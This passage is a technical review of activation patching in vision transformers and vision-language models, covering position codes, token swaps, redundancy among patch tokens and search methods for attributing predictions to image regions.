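Mannes and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information. They exchanged only the position features, again at block 2, and measured accuracy on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. Exchanging them between the same patch of two different images lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. Exchanging them between different patches of one image lowered it by 24 to 31 points more in the three classifiers tested, and in one example the answer changed from a coffee pot to a water jug. ImageNet labels don't depend on where an object is, so wrong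 positions can reduce accuracy even when the task is only to identify what the image shows. However, this edit scrambled positions across the whole image, and moving four tokens would presumably have a much smaller effect.

### Rotary codes apply the new position from then on

In a rotary model, a token contains no position information before the first layer, so copying it at that point amounts to cutting a square out of one image and pasting it into the other. Every following layer rotates the token's query and key by the angles for its new slot. Source token 73 was seven columns to the left of token 80, but once it is copied into slot 78, attention uses a distance of two columns.

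A token copied at layer 6 can carry information about its old position, especially if it came from near the edge of the image. Rotary attention leaves the values unrotated, but the rotations affect how much of each other token's value a token takes in. By layer 6, the copied token has therefore taken in a mixture that depends on its distances to all the other tokens in the source image. In four rotary models, Mannes and colleagues could read a token's row and column at block 4 with 95–100% accuracy at the border, but only 14–56% in the interior.

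Later layers can supply part of the new position. Mannes and colleagues switched off all rotations in blocks 0–5 and restored them from block 6 onwards. They measured spatial structure by how much more similar tokens of neighbouring patches are than tokens of distant patches. By block 11, the last block, 50–71% of the lost structure had returned. Recovery was weaker when they switched off only the row rotations or only the column rotations. Probes for the missing coordinate then scored 0.21 to 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the intact model. In these experiments position was missing from the entire image, whereas a moved token has a wrong position among correctly placed neighbours. How quickly the network corrects such a token is still unknown.

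Some models use both learned position vectors and rotations. A moved token then keeps its old learned vector while attention rotates it according to the new slot, so the two signals conflict. In a ViT-B of this type, Mannes and colleagues found that the learned vectors supply most of the spatial structure in the early blocks and the rotations supply most of it in the late blocks. Turning off the rotations made exact position slightly easier for a probe to read from the tokens (89% against 85%), but reduced ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%. Evidently, the model can't always use position information that a probe can read.

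### How long the old position lasts

For learned position codes, measurements by Mannes and colleagues show how much information about exact position a late patch would carry. They shuffled the image content across the grid before probing, so the probe could not infer position from the content. Random guessing would give 0.5% accuracy.

| ViT-B model | Entering block 2 | Entering block 6 | Entering block 11 |
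|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 100% | 44.7% | 8.1% |
| AugReg, supervised on ImageNet-1k | 99.9% | 86.3% | 35.3% |
| DINO, trained without labels | 96.6% | 79.7% | 68.8% |
| SAM, supervised on ImageNet-1k | 100% | 97.5% | 91.3% |

SAM here means sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method, not the segmentation model of the same name. A token copied at block 11 has lost most of its readable position information in the first model but kept nearly all of it in the last, although both are classifiers of the same size, so depth alone is a poor guide to how much position information a token carries. In the image encoder DINOv2-Large, Li and colleagues found that patch coordinates remain fairly easy to decode until layer 21 of 24, where the error rises markedly.

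Rotary models can also have position information in their output. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO saw*, tested image encoders on microscope images of uniform materials, where the content gives no clue to up, down, left or right. In a small DINOv2 model, some output channels formed a smooth gradient across the grid whatever the image showed. A linear probe that used all channels explained at least 80% of the variation in such gradients. The rotary DINOv3 also had position information in its output, and this grew in the individual channels with depth, whereas in DINOv2 it faded. Pawlowsky and colleagues found much less position information in CLIP and in classifiers trained on labels.

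Position can produce a patching effect even when the copied content is useless. Mannes and colleagues showed this in a classifier with a learned position code. They shuffled the patch contents in the target run, then copied in the first MLP's output from a normal run at the same positions. This raised their score for spatial structure to 0.72. Copying from an unrelated image gave 0.73, although it cut classification accuracy from 48% to under 1%. Copying from the original image with its positions shuffled gave only 0.26. Researchers who patch by equal index can use an unrelated source image as a control, because any recovery it also produces can't come from the object of interest.

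### Swapping objects and swapping strips

The most direct test of what a moved token keeps is the strip swap from *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, mentioned earlier as a coarse form of matching. Each image shows three items of equal size in a row or a column, and the vision-language model completes a sentence such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". Suppose the clean image shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, so the answer is "red", and the counterfactual image shows them in the opposite order. The researchers copy the counterfactual's red square, which is on the right, onto the clean image's red square on the left. They also copy the counterfactual's blue square, which is on the left, onto the clean image's blue square on the right.

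Every slot keeps its colour under this swap. The answer would still be "red" if the tokens carried only colour, but it should change to "blue" if they also carry their original position, because the red square now has the tokens of a square on the right. The researchers ran this on 100 image pairs for each setting and direction. They swapped the visual tokens at the projector's output and, in separate runs, at each layer of the language model.

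In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping the squares' tokens together with those of the vertical strips of background around them reliably changed the answer, but swapping only the squares' tokens didn't at any layer. The effect of the larger swap appeared as soon as the researchers swapped the visual tokens and lasted until about layer 23 of the language model's 28, when the last word of the prompt had already received the information it needed.

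The two conditions differ greatly in size:

| Model | Visual tokens | Tokens per object | Strip width | Replaced in object swap | Replaced in strip swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 12 × 12 = 144 | 2 × 2 | 4 columns | 8 | 96 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16 × 16 = 256 | 3 × 3 | 3 columns | 18 | 96 |
| Pixtral-12B | 15 × 15 = 225 | 2 × 2 | 2 columns | 8 | 60 |

In Qwen2-VL-7B the strips cover two thirds of the image and leave only the four middle columns in place. The strip swap therefore changes both which tokens move and how many, and neither the paper nor its appendix includes a control of matching size. The paper's only random control is for a different experiment, which adds directions to the visual tokens. In Qwen2-VL-7B the strips contain 96 tokens and leave only 48 others, so a separate set of the same size isn't possible. Gemma has 160 tokens outside the strips, so the control would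 be possible there. Swapping the strips' background without the squares would also help, but the paper doesn't report that either.

Size alone seems an unlikely explanation, though, because the answer changes to the particular colour that the swapped order predicts. Probes provide further evidence. The researchers trained them on only the squares' tokens to distinguish left, middle and right, then applied them to the background. In Gemma's vision encoder, which has a learned position code, the probe already worked on the background before the first attention layer. It gave the correct label an average probability of 0.90 in the object's column and 0.20 elsewhere. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which has a rotary one, this pattern was absent at the start, emerged over the first five layers and was clear by layer 10. The background therefore contains position information that the probes can detect, but nobody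 has shown how much of a strip the swap needs.

The strip result also held on diagonal arrangements in Qwen2-VL-7B, and on 15 real backgrounds in Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma. In Qwen3-VL-8B, however, the strip swap had no effect when applied to the projector's output and worked only from layer 1 of the language model. This model also receives visual features at deeper layers, so replacing the projected tokens alone leaves some of the old information in place. In Pixtral the swap worked only in layers 8–17, which suggests that its language model computes most of the order itself.

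"Left" can mean the left part of the image or the leftmost of three objects, and the tokens encode both. To separate these, the researchers shifted the row of squares to the left in one image and to the right in the other, so that the two meanings predicted different colours after the swap. Both colours received substantial probability. Gemma's encoder represented position in the image especially strongly. A probe trained to distinguish left, middle and right on one layout was correct at most 10% of the time on the shifted layout, where chance is 33%. In Qwen2-VL-7B, accuracy on the same test was 33–60% from layer 5 on.

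### Removing the order information

The same study then tried to take the order information out of the visual tokens. The researchers replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square alone in the centre of an image, and replaced all background tokens with those from an empty image. The colours stayed, and the vision encoder's information about how the squares were arranged was gone. (The background tokens of an empty image presumably still carry their own coordinates, so the step doesn't remove position altogether.)

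Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% on squares, 62% on shapes and 43% on pictures of objects, where chance was 33%. Gemma's accuracy fell from 98–99% to 54–64%. Most other results were also above chance, but Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell to 19% on objects. Pixtral's accuracy on shapes rose from 55% to 78%, which fits the evidence that it relies little on the vision encoder for order.

After removing the encoder's order information, the researchers again swapped only the squares' tokens, and this time the answer changed. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the effect appeared only when they patched language-model layers 11 to 20. The language model evidently adds its own order information to the object tokens when the vision encoder doesn't supply it. Some of these results rest on few pairs, because the researchers could use only pairs that the model still answered correctly after the removal.

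The object tokens can carry order information that affects the answer, but the object swap failed in the intact model because the unpatched background tokens still encoded the original arrangement and outweighed them. When swapping a moved object fails, the reason may be only that tokens outside the patch set still encode the object's old position.

### Changing the position code and leaving the image alone

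Researchers can also change a patch's position code without moving its content. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep every pixel fixed and replace each patch's column number w with W − 1 − w inside the vision encoder, where W is the number of columns. With 14 columns, a patch in column 3 receives the position code of column 10. In a rotary model this changes the rotation angles, and in a model with a learned code it reorders the table of position vectors. The researchers then compare the model's answer with its answer for a real mirror image.

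They describe the edit as a denoising patch of a single variable, the assignment of positions to content, with the mirrored image as the clean run. The formula gives the new value, so the edit doesn't need activations from a second run. The edit doesn't mirror some things, including the pixels inside each patch and the order in which the tokens enter the language model.

On 383 left-right questions from the CV-Bench benchmark, the three main models usually gave the mirror-image answer:

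| Model | Position code in the encoder | Agreement with the real mirror image | Agreement without the edit | Answers flipped by random reordering that keeps the objects' order | Extra flips when random reordering reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Rotary | 93.2% | 8.6% | 31.2% | 31.0 points |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Both | 89.6% | 6.3% | 16.6% | 28.0 points |
| InternVL3-2B | Learned | 84.3% | 19.8% | 43.5% | 26.1 points |

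The agreement figures are not decisive because these questions have only two possible answers, so any edit that confuses the model enough to change its answer will produce the mirror-image answer on most items. The two right-hand columns come from controls for this problem. Cui and colleagues reordered the position columns at random and separated the cases in which the two objects kept their left-right order from those in which it reversed. They did this after the main runs, for questions that the model had answered correctly on both the original and the mirrored image and whose objects they could locate. Reversing the order caused more flips than preserving it in every model, with differences from 18.9 points in Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 31.0 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The objects' order in the position code therefore matters, but disturbing the code flips many answers even when the order stays the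 same.

Another control shifted the position columns by half the width of the grid. It flipped 77.6–84.0% of the answers, nearly as many as the mirror in some models. Some of these flips are expected because the shift swaps the left and right halves of the image, which reverses the order of any two objects on opposite sides of the middle. But in InternVL3-2B, the shift flipped 97% of the answers when it kept the objects' order and only 83% when it reversed their order, so object order can't explain the flips in that model.

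Questions with four options give a better test because a confused model can also choose a wrong answer other than the mirror-image one. On the What'sUp benchmark, the options are left, right, on and under. The mirrored code changed nearly every left-right answer, and 72–95% of all the answers moved to the opposite side. In the Qwen models, only 3–39% of the answers changed by random reordering went to the opposite side, compared with the 33% expected from a random choice among the other three options. The half-grid shift again resembled the mirror. So a coherent rearrangement of the position code can move an answer to the opposite side, but the 84–93% agreement on CV-Bench overstates how much of the effect is specific to mirroring.

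Cui and colleagues also ran the converse test, mirroring the pixels and then mirroring the position numbers back so that the content kept its position code when it moved. In the three main models, the answer moved away from the mirror-image answer on 76–91% of the CV-Bench questions. Up-down answers depended less clearly on the code. Mirroring the row numbers changed only 51–70% of them on CV-Bench, and random guessing after a disturbance would change about half.

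Mirroring the visual tokens' column numbers in the language model changed at most 2.8% of left-right answers. This is a weak test in Qwen2.5-VL, because the edit barely changes the rotation angles, but in InternVL3 it changes them substantially and the result was similar. This fits the strip swap, in which tokens moved from the right into slots on the left still meant "right". When Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's column code, left-right accuracy fell to about 50%. Mirroring both the order and the position numbers of the visual tokens in the language model then flipped about 30% of the few answers that still followed the image. That would be a weak form of the backup in the language model.

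In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a token moved before the last encoder block would probably receive much of its left-right position at the new place, whereas a token moved after the encoder keeps its old position. Four of the 32 encoder blocks let every patch attend to the whole image, and the other 28 restrict attention to windows. Mirroring the column numbers in the last block alone flipped 72.5% of the answers that followed the image. Mirroring them in the four global blocks flipped 95.4%, and mirroring them in all the windowed blocks flipped 6.7%.

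Position edits affect more than spatial answers. Mirroring the column numbers lowered the two Qwen2.5-VL models' accuracy on counting questions by 15.6 and 18.3 points. On images of single printed words, the models no longer read any word correctly, and about a third of their readings began with the word's last letters in reverse.

### Moving content, position or both

A researcher who moves a token therefore has to decide what should move with it:

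| What moves | With a learned code | With a rotary code | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | Copy the patch's vector before the model adds the position vector | Copy the token before the first layer | What does the model do with this content at the new place? |
| Position code only | Reorder the position vectors | Change the rotation angles | Does the answer depend on where the code places unchanged content? |
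| Both | Copy the complete token, at any layer | Copy the token and keep using its source coordinates in later layers | Does everything stored in the token, its old place included, change the answer? |

For a question such as "What colour is the object?", moving only the content is usually the right choice, because it shows whether the new colour takes effect at the target position without a second signal that indicates the old position. Moving the position code suits a question such as "Which object is on the left?", if the researcher also tries reorderings that keep the objects' order. Moving both, as in the strip swap, suits questions about what a token has stored by a given layer.

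A token copied to a new position midway through a rotary encoder keeps the information earlier layers added at its old position, while later layers rotate it for the new one. If the patch has little effect, the model may not use the token's content, or the two positions may have interfered with each other. Copying between tokens with the same index avoids this conflict, which is another reason to prefer image pairs in which nothing moves.

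If a patch in a later layer has to move content to a different position, replacing only part of the target's vector, as Lepori and colleagues did with colour, comes closest to moving the content alone. This keeps out the source's position only if the replaced dimensions don't also encode position. One can check this by running a position probe on the patched tokens. It should still predict the target's coordinates.

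## Single patches, neighbourhoods and redundancy

Replacing one patch token often changes almost nothing, even when everything is in the same position in both images and the object clearly decides the answer. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) saw similar behaviour in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* when they corrupted randomly chosen patches of the images themselves. They used photographs that DeiT-small, a small image classifier, had labelled correctly. The classifier misclassified 1.8% of them with 32 of the 196 patches corrupted, and 7.4% with 96 corrupted. However, a single patch of noise optimised to mislead the classifier succeeded on 61.5% of photographs. One reason ordinary patches rarely have that much influence is redundancy. Several tokens carry the same evidence, so the model can do without any one of them.

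### A toy object with nine patches

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in an invented example. An object fills a 3 × 3 block of image patches, and each of its nine patch tokens supplies one unit of evidence for the clean answer. The corrupted image lacks the object and supplies no evidence. The score depends only on the number of units, in one of three ways:

- **Additive:** every unit raises the score by the same amount.
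- **Ceiling:** every unit raises the score until there are four, and further units add nothing.
- **All-or-nothing:** the score is zero below four units and at its maximum from four units on.

For denoising, the table gives recovery. For noising, it gives the cost, meaning the share of the clean-corrupted gap that the patch removes.

| Object tokens replaced | Additive, either direction | Ceiling, denoising | Ceiling, noising | All-or-nothing, denoising | All-or-nothing, noising |
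|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 44% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 56% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 6 | 67% | 100% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a ceiling, noising one token leaves eight units, twice as many as required, so the effect is 0%. Denoising one token restores 25%. In the all-or-nothing case, a researcher who tests the nine tokens one at a time finds no effect from either noising or denoising, and may conclude that the model does not use the object. Replacing all nine shows the full effect in every case.

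*How to use and interpret activation patching* describes the two extremes as logic gates. In an OR gate, either of two components is enough for the answer, so noising one has no effect. In an AND gate, the model needs both, so denoising one has no effect. For the all-or-nothing object, patching a single token has no effect in either direction because one token is too few to reach the threshold and the remaining eight are enough to pass it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves the OR case for a simplified network, removing components from the weights instead of noising them. When each of several components can flip the decision alone, patching in any one of them flips it, while removing any one changes nothing.

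The choice of measure can also create an apparent threshold. If the researcher records only whether the top answer changed, even an object whose patches contribute additively will look all-or-nothing. Probabilities cause a milder form of the same problem. It is worth checking the logit difference before attributing a flat result to redundancy.

### The interaction of two positions

Let E(i) be the effect of replacing the token at position i, and E(i, j) the effect of replacing the tokens at i and j together. The interaction of the two positions is

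I(i, j) = E(i, j) − E(i) − E(j).

It is zero if the two effects simply add up. A positive value means that the pair has a larger effect than the sum of its single effects, and a negative value means that it has a smaller one. What this implies about the model depends on the direction of patching:

| | Denoising | Noising |
|---|---|---|
| Either token is enough | 100 − 100 − 100 = −100 | 100 − 0 − 0 = +100 |
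| The model needs both tokens | 100 − 0 − 0 = +100 | 100 − 100 − 100 = −100 |

A positive interaction therefore indicates redundancy under noising and mutual dependence under denoising, so readers can't interpret the sign unless the study also reports whether the patches were noised or denoised. A negative interaction under denoising can mean redundancy, but *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) points out that it can also mean the two pieces of evidence conflict. That paper counts a pair as redundant only if either piece alone is nearly enough and the two together do about as well as the stronger one. Researchers can make the same check by looking at E(i), E(j) and E(i, j) separately.

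Noising patches in pairs does not always reveal redundancy. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of noising a set equals the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every pair and every larger subset. In the toy example with a ceiling, noising all nine tokens has an effect of 100%, but all nine single effects and all 36 pairwise interactions are zero. The smallest sets with a nonzero term contain six tokens. There are 84 such sets, each with a term of 25 percentage points, and the terms for larger sets cancel most of that total. Replacing the whole set and reporting its effect is simpler than explaining the result through these terms.

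Interactions between attention heads in language models can be large. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured them mainly on a task where the model should complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, denoising head 9 in layer 9 raised the logit difference by 2.575, while noising it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. The head's interaction with the rest of the model is therefore 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281. For one token in the toy example with a ceiling, the same calculation gives 0 − 25 = −25 points.

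They also prove that this gap is limited by how far apart the clean and corrupted runs are and how nonlinearly the rest of the network responds. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). On the names task, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names. If this carries over to images, noising and denoising should agree more closely when an object is recoloured than when it is replaced with grass.

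Noising a larger set of heads doesn't always have a larger effect. Noising the 26 heads known to perform the name task lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered it by only 3.68. Some of the other heads help while the 26 are intact but push towards the wrong name once the 26 are noised.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) calculates how much single-token tests can miss in an idealised case. It summarises each patched site by one number and lets the score be any polynomial of degree three or less in those numbers. With two sites, the polynomial has ten coefficients, but patching one site at a time provides only seven independent constraints, which leaves 30% of the degrees of freedom undetermined. With five sites, 71.4% are undetermined. The same formula gives 87% for nine sites (220 coefficients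 and 28 constraints).

Real networks are less extreme. In 185 runs on three language models, Kadu and colleagues found that single-site patching always detected at least some of an interaction of this kind, but in 171 runs the interaction they predicted showed up more than ten times as strongly, in mean square, when they patched both sites together. For one pair of heads in the name task, the interaction was tiny. When they changed the earlier head while controlling the later head's output, the later head's effect changed by a median of 2.6% of its typical size. Because interactions vary this much, researchers have to measure them for the tokens they care about.

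### How attention dilutes a change to one token

Attention produces some redundancy even without a threshold, because its weights must add up to one. Suppose a class token attends only to k object tokens, which all have the same key and value. Each object token then receives a weight of 1/k. If a researcher changes the value of one of them but not its key, the attention output moves by 1/k of the change, or 11% with nine tokens.

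Replacing a complete token also changes its key, which can make the effect even smaller. If the new token receives no attention, the weight on each of the other k − 1 tokens rises to 1/(k − 1). These tokens all have the same value, so the output does not change. This is why noising an ear with a patch of grass can have no effect, even though the class token was attending to the ear.

Background tokens usually receive some weight too. Suppose an image has 196 patch tokens, nine of them on the object, and each object token's attention score is 3 higher than a background token's. Softmax converts scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score, so an object token receives e³ ≈ 20 times the weight of a background token. The nine object tokens together receive 49.2% of the attention. If only one of them is present, it receives 9.3%, so denoising one token restores 19% of the object's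 attention. If one is missing, the other eight receive 46.1%, so noising one token removes only 6% of it. These unequal effects arise in a single attention head with no built-in ceiling.

Two studies outside vision support this account. *AttnTrace* (2025) shows that in language models, the highest attention weight any important token can receive falls as the number of important tokens with similar internal states increases. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if attention scores stay within a fixed range, the weights must spread out as the number of items increases. In the example above, where scores differ by at most 3, no token out of 196 can receive more than 9.3% of the attention.

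Attention also creates redundancy by copying information between tokens, so noising the ear's token at layer 6 doesn't remove what has already been copied to other tokens. The same reasoning applies to register tokens that hold the same information, and to parallel routes through a vision-language model.

### Growing a token set one token at a time

If single tokens are too small and the researcher has no object mask, a search procedure can assemble the set. The most common is greedy search, which tests each token alone, keeps the one with the largest effect, then tests each remaining token together with the one it kept, and so on. On a 14 × 14 grid, testing each token alone takes 196 runs, growing a set to nine tokens takes 196 + 195 + … + 188 = 1,728, and ranking all 196 tokens takes 19,306.

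In the toy example with a ceiling, greedy denoising finds four object tokens and then stops making progress because the score has reached its maximum. These four form a sufficient set, but the choice is arbitrary because the other five carry the same evidence. In the all-or-nothing case, no single token has any effect at the start, so the search picks at random until it has three object tokens. By then it has added 59 tokens on average, most of them background.

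Searching in both directions at once helps with the ceiling. Methods that search for important regions of an image often score a set by the response it restores plus the response lost when it is removed, which in patching terms is the recovery from denoising plus the drop from noising. In the ceiling example, this combined score rises by 25 points with each of the first four object tokens, stays level at the fifth and rises by 25 points with each of the last four. The score therefore favours continuing to all nine tokens, although the search may add some background at the level step.

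The same pattern shows why greedy search has no guarantee here. The standard guarantee applies to submodular scores, meaning that the gain from adding a given item never increases as the set grows. In the toy example, the gain falls to zero at the fifth token and then rises again. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the combined score is never submodular, except in trivial cases where effects simply add up. Greedy search still worked well in the paper's experiments, so the missing guarantee is a reason to check the result rather than avoid the method.

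A more practical problem with greedy search is that the number of runs grows with the square of the number of regions. PhaseWin scans all remaining regions once per phase, keeps the best one, discards weak candidates and retests only a small group of promising ones, so its number of runs grows in proportion to the number of regions. An earlier version, *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025), retained more than 95% of greedy search's faithfulness with about 20% of the computation. *Less is More* (2025) saves runs by building the ranking from both ends, using the weakest candidates in each round to fill the bottom. All three methods add and remove regions of the input image. Applying them to activations should be straightforward, but their measured savings may not carry over.

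Another option is to learn a ranking. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns one score for each token, so that the top k tokens form nested sets as k grows. The researchers ran a small trial on the 196 patch tokens of ViT-B/16, using one photograph of a dog and a cat. They kept the top k patches, filled each remaining patch with its mean colour, and measured how much of the model's preference for the dog remained at each k. A trial on one image shows only that the procedure runs on a vision transformer. But it is better to report the whole curve than the effect at a single set size, because the curve would distinguish all three rules in the toy example.

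### Averaging over many sets

Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members, average over all paths through the possible sets, whereas greedy search follows only one. In principle, the researcher adds the tokens in every possible order, records how much the score changes when each token is added, and averages those changes for each token. In the toy example, every object token receives 11% of the total, whichever rule the model follows, because the total is divided equally among nine identical tokens. The method finds the tokens that one-at-a-time noising misses.

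However, the averages don't show which rule the model follows, and each token's share is smaller in larger objects. If an object had 36 equally informative tokens, each would get 2.8%, which is easy to overlook next to a small distinctive patch. Gu, Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that such averaging may dilute the importance of correlated regions.

Shapley-style averaging also exists for pairs. *MultiSHAP* (2025), which pairs image patches with words, computes the interaction of i and j with a set S already in place:

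Δ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S),

where v is the score when only the listed tokens have their clean content. With S empty and the score measured from the corrupted baseline, this is the denoising interaction I(i, j). The method then averages Δ(S) over all sets S, which can hide a great deal. In the all-or-nothing example, two object tokens have an interaction of +100 points when two others are already in place, because the model then needs both. When three others are in place, either one is enough and the interaction is −100. At every other size it is zero. The Shapley weights give each size the same total weight, so the average is exactly zero for every pair in an object that depends entirely on combinations of tokens.

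Computing exact averages requires the score of every possible subset, which takes 512 runs for nine tokens and about 10⁵⁹ for 196, so researchers estimate the averages from random samples. A thousand random orders of 196 tokens take 196,000 runs. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) give realistic sample sizes for CLIP, where 196 image tokens and 30 text tokens form 25,425 pairs. They used 131,072 sampled scores for Shapley interactions and about 2.1 million for a related average, the Banzhaf index. The larger number is practical because CLIP encodes image and text separately, so every masked image can be combined with every masked caption. The Banzhaf version also lets them keep most tokens in most samples, which avoids nearly empty images unlike the model's training images.

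To reduce the number of pairs, Baniecki and colleagues by default keep the 72 tokens with the largest individual scores, which leaves 2,556 pairs. Averaged scores are a reasonable basis for this filter. If it used scores from noising one token at a time, it would discard all nine object tokens in the toy example with a ceiling before the search for interactions began. Estimating interactions now takes less compute. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) uses 1,000 to 100,000 CLIP runs for inputs of about 60–72 tokens. That is practical for a few images and one layer, but a sweep over 24 layers and hundreds of photographs would take a lot of compute.

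### Patching one neighbourhood into a blank image

Researchers can replace each token along with its neighbourhood, the tokens around it, as a compromise that takes much less computation than searching for the tokens that belong together. In *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested this on several image classifiers. Their method, CAAP, produces a map of how strongly each patch of a photograph supports a given class.

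The target run uses a plain white image. To score one patch, Izadi and colleagues take its activations from the photograph's run and place them at the same position in the white image's run. They do this at every layer in about the first two thirds of the network (16 of 24 layers in the large models). The patch's score is the classifier's resulting class score. This is denoising with a blank image as the corrupted one, except that the result is a raw class score instead of recovery.

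The other patch tokens keep their white-image activations throughout, so they never respond to the inserted content. The class token attends to the inserted tokens directly, and those tokens begin updating again after the last patched layer. Evidence that would normally reach the class token through one of the other patch tokens is therefore lost, unless it had already reached the inserted token in the photograph's run. In return, the method is fast, because each patch gets its own copy of the class token and one pass computes all the scores.

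Izadi and colleagues compared four neighbourhoods. Away from the border, these contain one token (no padding), five tokens (a diamond made up of the patch and its four direct neighbours), nine tokens (3 × 3, their default) and 25 tokens (5 × 5). On CLIP-L/14, all three larger neighbourhoods gave maps that predicted the model's behaviour and located the object better than the single-token maps did. An appendix repeats the comparison on ViT-L/16, DINOv2-L/14 and DeiT3-L/16, where padding again improved the maps. We would expect some of this improvement from dilution, because a 224-pixel image gives CLIP-L/14 256 patches, so a single inserted token is mixed with 255 white ones.

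They also varied the last patched layer from 1 to 23. On CLIP-L/14 and the other three models, the maps were best when patching stopped at an intermediate layer. Tokens attended increasingly to their own object up to the middle layers and then more to the background. Early-layer tokens contain little evidence about the class, while a late-layer background token may have picked up enough information about the object to raise the class score by itself. Because each test patches all layers up to the cutoff, the sweep doesn't show which individual layers matter. The choice of blank image (white, black, mean colour, noise or blurred noise) made little difference.

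Izadi and colleagues measured how well a map predicts the model's behaviour by removing the highest-ranked pixels step by step and averaging the class score over the steps (deletion, where lower is better). They also started from a blurred image and restored the highest-ranked pixels first (insertion, where higher is better). On CLIP-L/14, CAAP scored 34.4% on deletion and 75.9% on insertion.

For comparison, they pasted the same 3 × 3 blocks of pixels into a white image and recorded the class score, without changing any activations. This pixel version scored 43.9% and 75.3%, so patching activations helped almost entirely on deletion. The difference between insertion and deletion is 41.5 points for CAAP and 31.5 for the pixel version. The paper prints 14.9 for the pixel version, which doesn't match its two scores.

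Three further measures compare the maps with hand-drawn object outlines. AUPR1 measures how well high scores pick out the object, AUPR0 measures how well low scores pick out the background, and the pointing game counts how often the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. Higher is better for all three:

| Model and measure | CAAP | Same 3 × 3 blocks as pixels | Best of ten other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
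| CLIP-L/14, AUPR1 | 66.4% | 55.3% | 57.0% |
| CLIP-L/14, AUPR0 | 84.9% | 75.6% | 77.9% |
| CLIP-L/14, pointing game | 74.2% | 59.4% | 56.3% |
| DINOv2-L/14, AUPR1 | 52.8% | 48.1% | 50.1% |
| DINOv2-L/14, AUPR0 | 76.7% | 72.8% | 77.7% |
| DINOv2-L/14, pointing game | 41.4% | 52.3% | 45.3% |

On CLIP-L/14, CAAP led by a wide margin. On DINOv2-L/14, it came third among the eleven methods in the main comparison on both AUPR0 and the pointing game. The gaps to the leaders are within the published margins of error (about 2 points for AUPR0 and 4 for the pointing game), but the pixel version beat CAAP by 11 points on the pointing game. Results also varied within the DINOv2 family, where CAAP led all three measures on the base model but none on the small one. Izadi and colleagues don't explain this variation.

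The same images were used to compare design choices and to compare CAAP with other methods, so the defaults may suit those images slightly too well. This is probably a minor problem, because one set of defaults worked across several models. In tests on other datasets with a ViT-B/16 classifier, CAAP had the largest gap between insertion and deletion scores for pet and food photographs, but not for ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images.

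### Is the gain only smoothing?

Smoothing is a simpler explanation for the advantage of 3 × 3 blocks than the idea that neighbouring tokens provide evidence together that none provides alone. Neighbouring blocks share most of their tokens, so neighbouring patches receive similar scores. This smooths the map, and smoothing alone can improve a map's evaluation scores. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found that smoothing existing maps for convolutional networks, an older type of image model, significantly improved how well some methods located objects.

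A short calculation separates the two explanations. Let s(j) be the effect of inserting token j alone, measured from the white image's score, and let W(i) be the effect of inserting the whole block around token i. Then

W(i) = sum of s(j) over the block + all interactions within the block.

If there are no interactions, W(i) is nine times the average single-token effect in the block. Multiplying a map by nine doesn't change the order of the patches, and all the measures above depend only on that order. A map of 3 × 3 blocks would then score exactly the same as a single-token map that someone had smoothed afterwards. (At the border a block contains fewer tokens, so this comparison should use sums instead of averages.)

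The toy object shows what a real interaction would look like. The columns on the right average the single-token recoveries over the same 3 × 3 block:

| Block centred on | Object tokens in the block | Block effect, ceiling | Block effect, all-or-nothing | Smoothed single effects, ceiling | Smoothed single effects, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's centre | 9 | 100% | 100% | 25% | 0% |
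| Middle of an object side | 6 | 100% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Object's corner | 4 | 100% | 100% | 11% | 0% |
| Background beside the middle of a side | 3 | 75% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Background beside a corner patch | 2 | 50% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Background diagonally outside a corner | 1 | 25% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

In the all-or-nothing case, the blocks recover exactly the nine object patches, while the single-token map is zero everywhere, so smoothing cannot reveal the object. In the case with a ceiling, single tokens already identify the object, each with a recovery of 25%, and the blocks only add a margin of background patches with scores of up to 75%.

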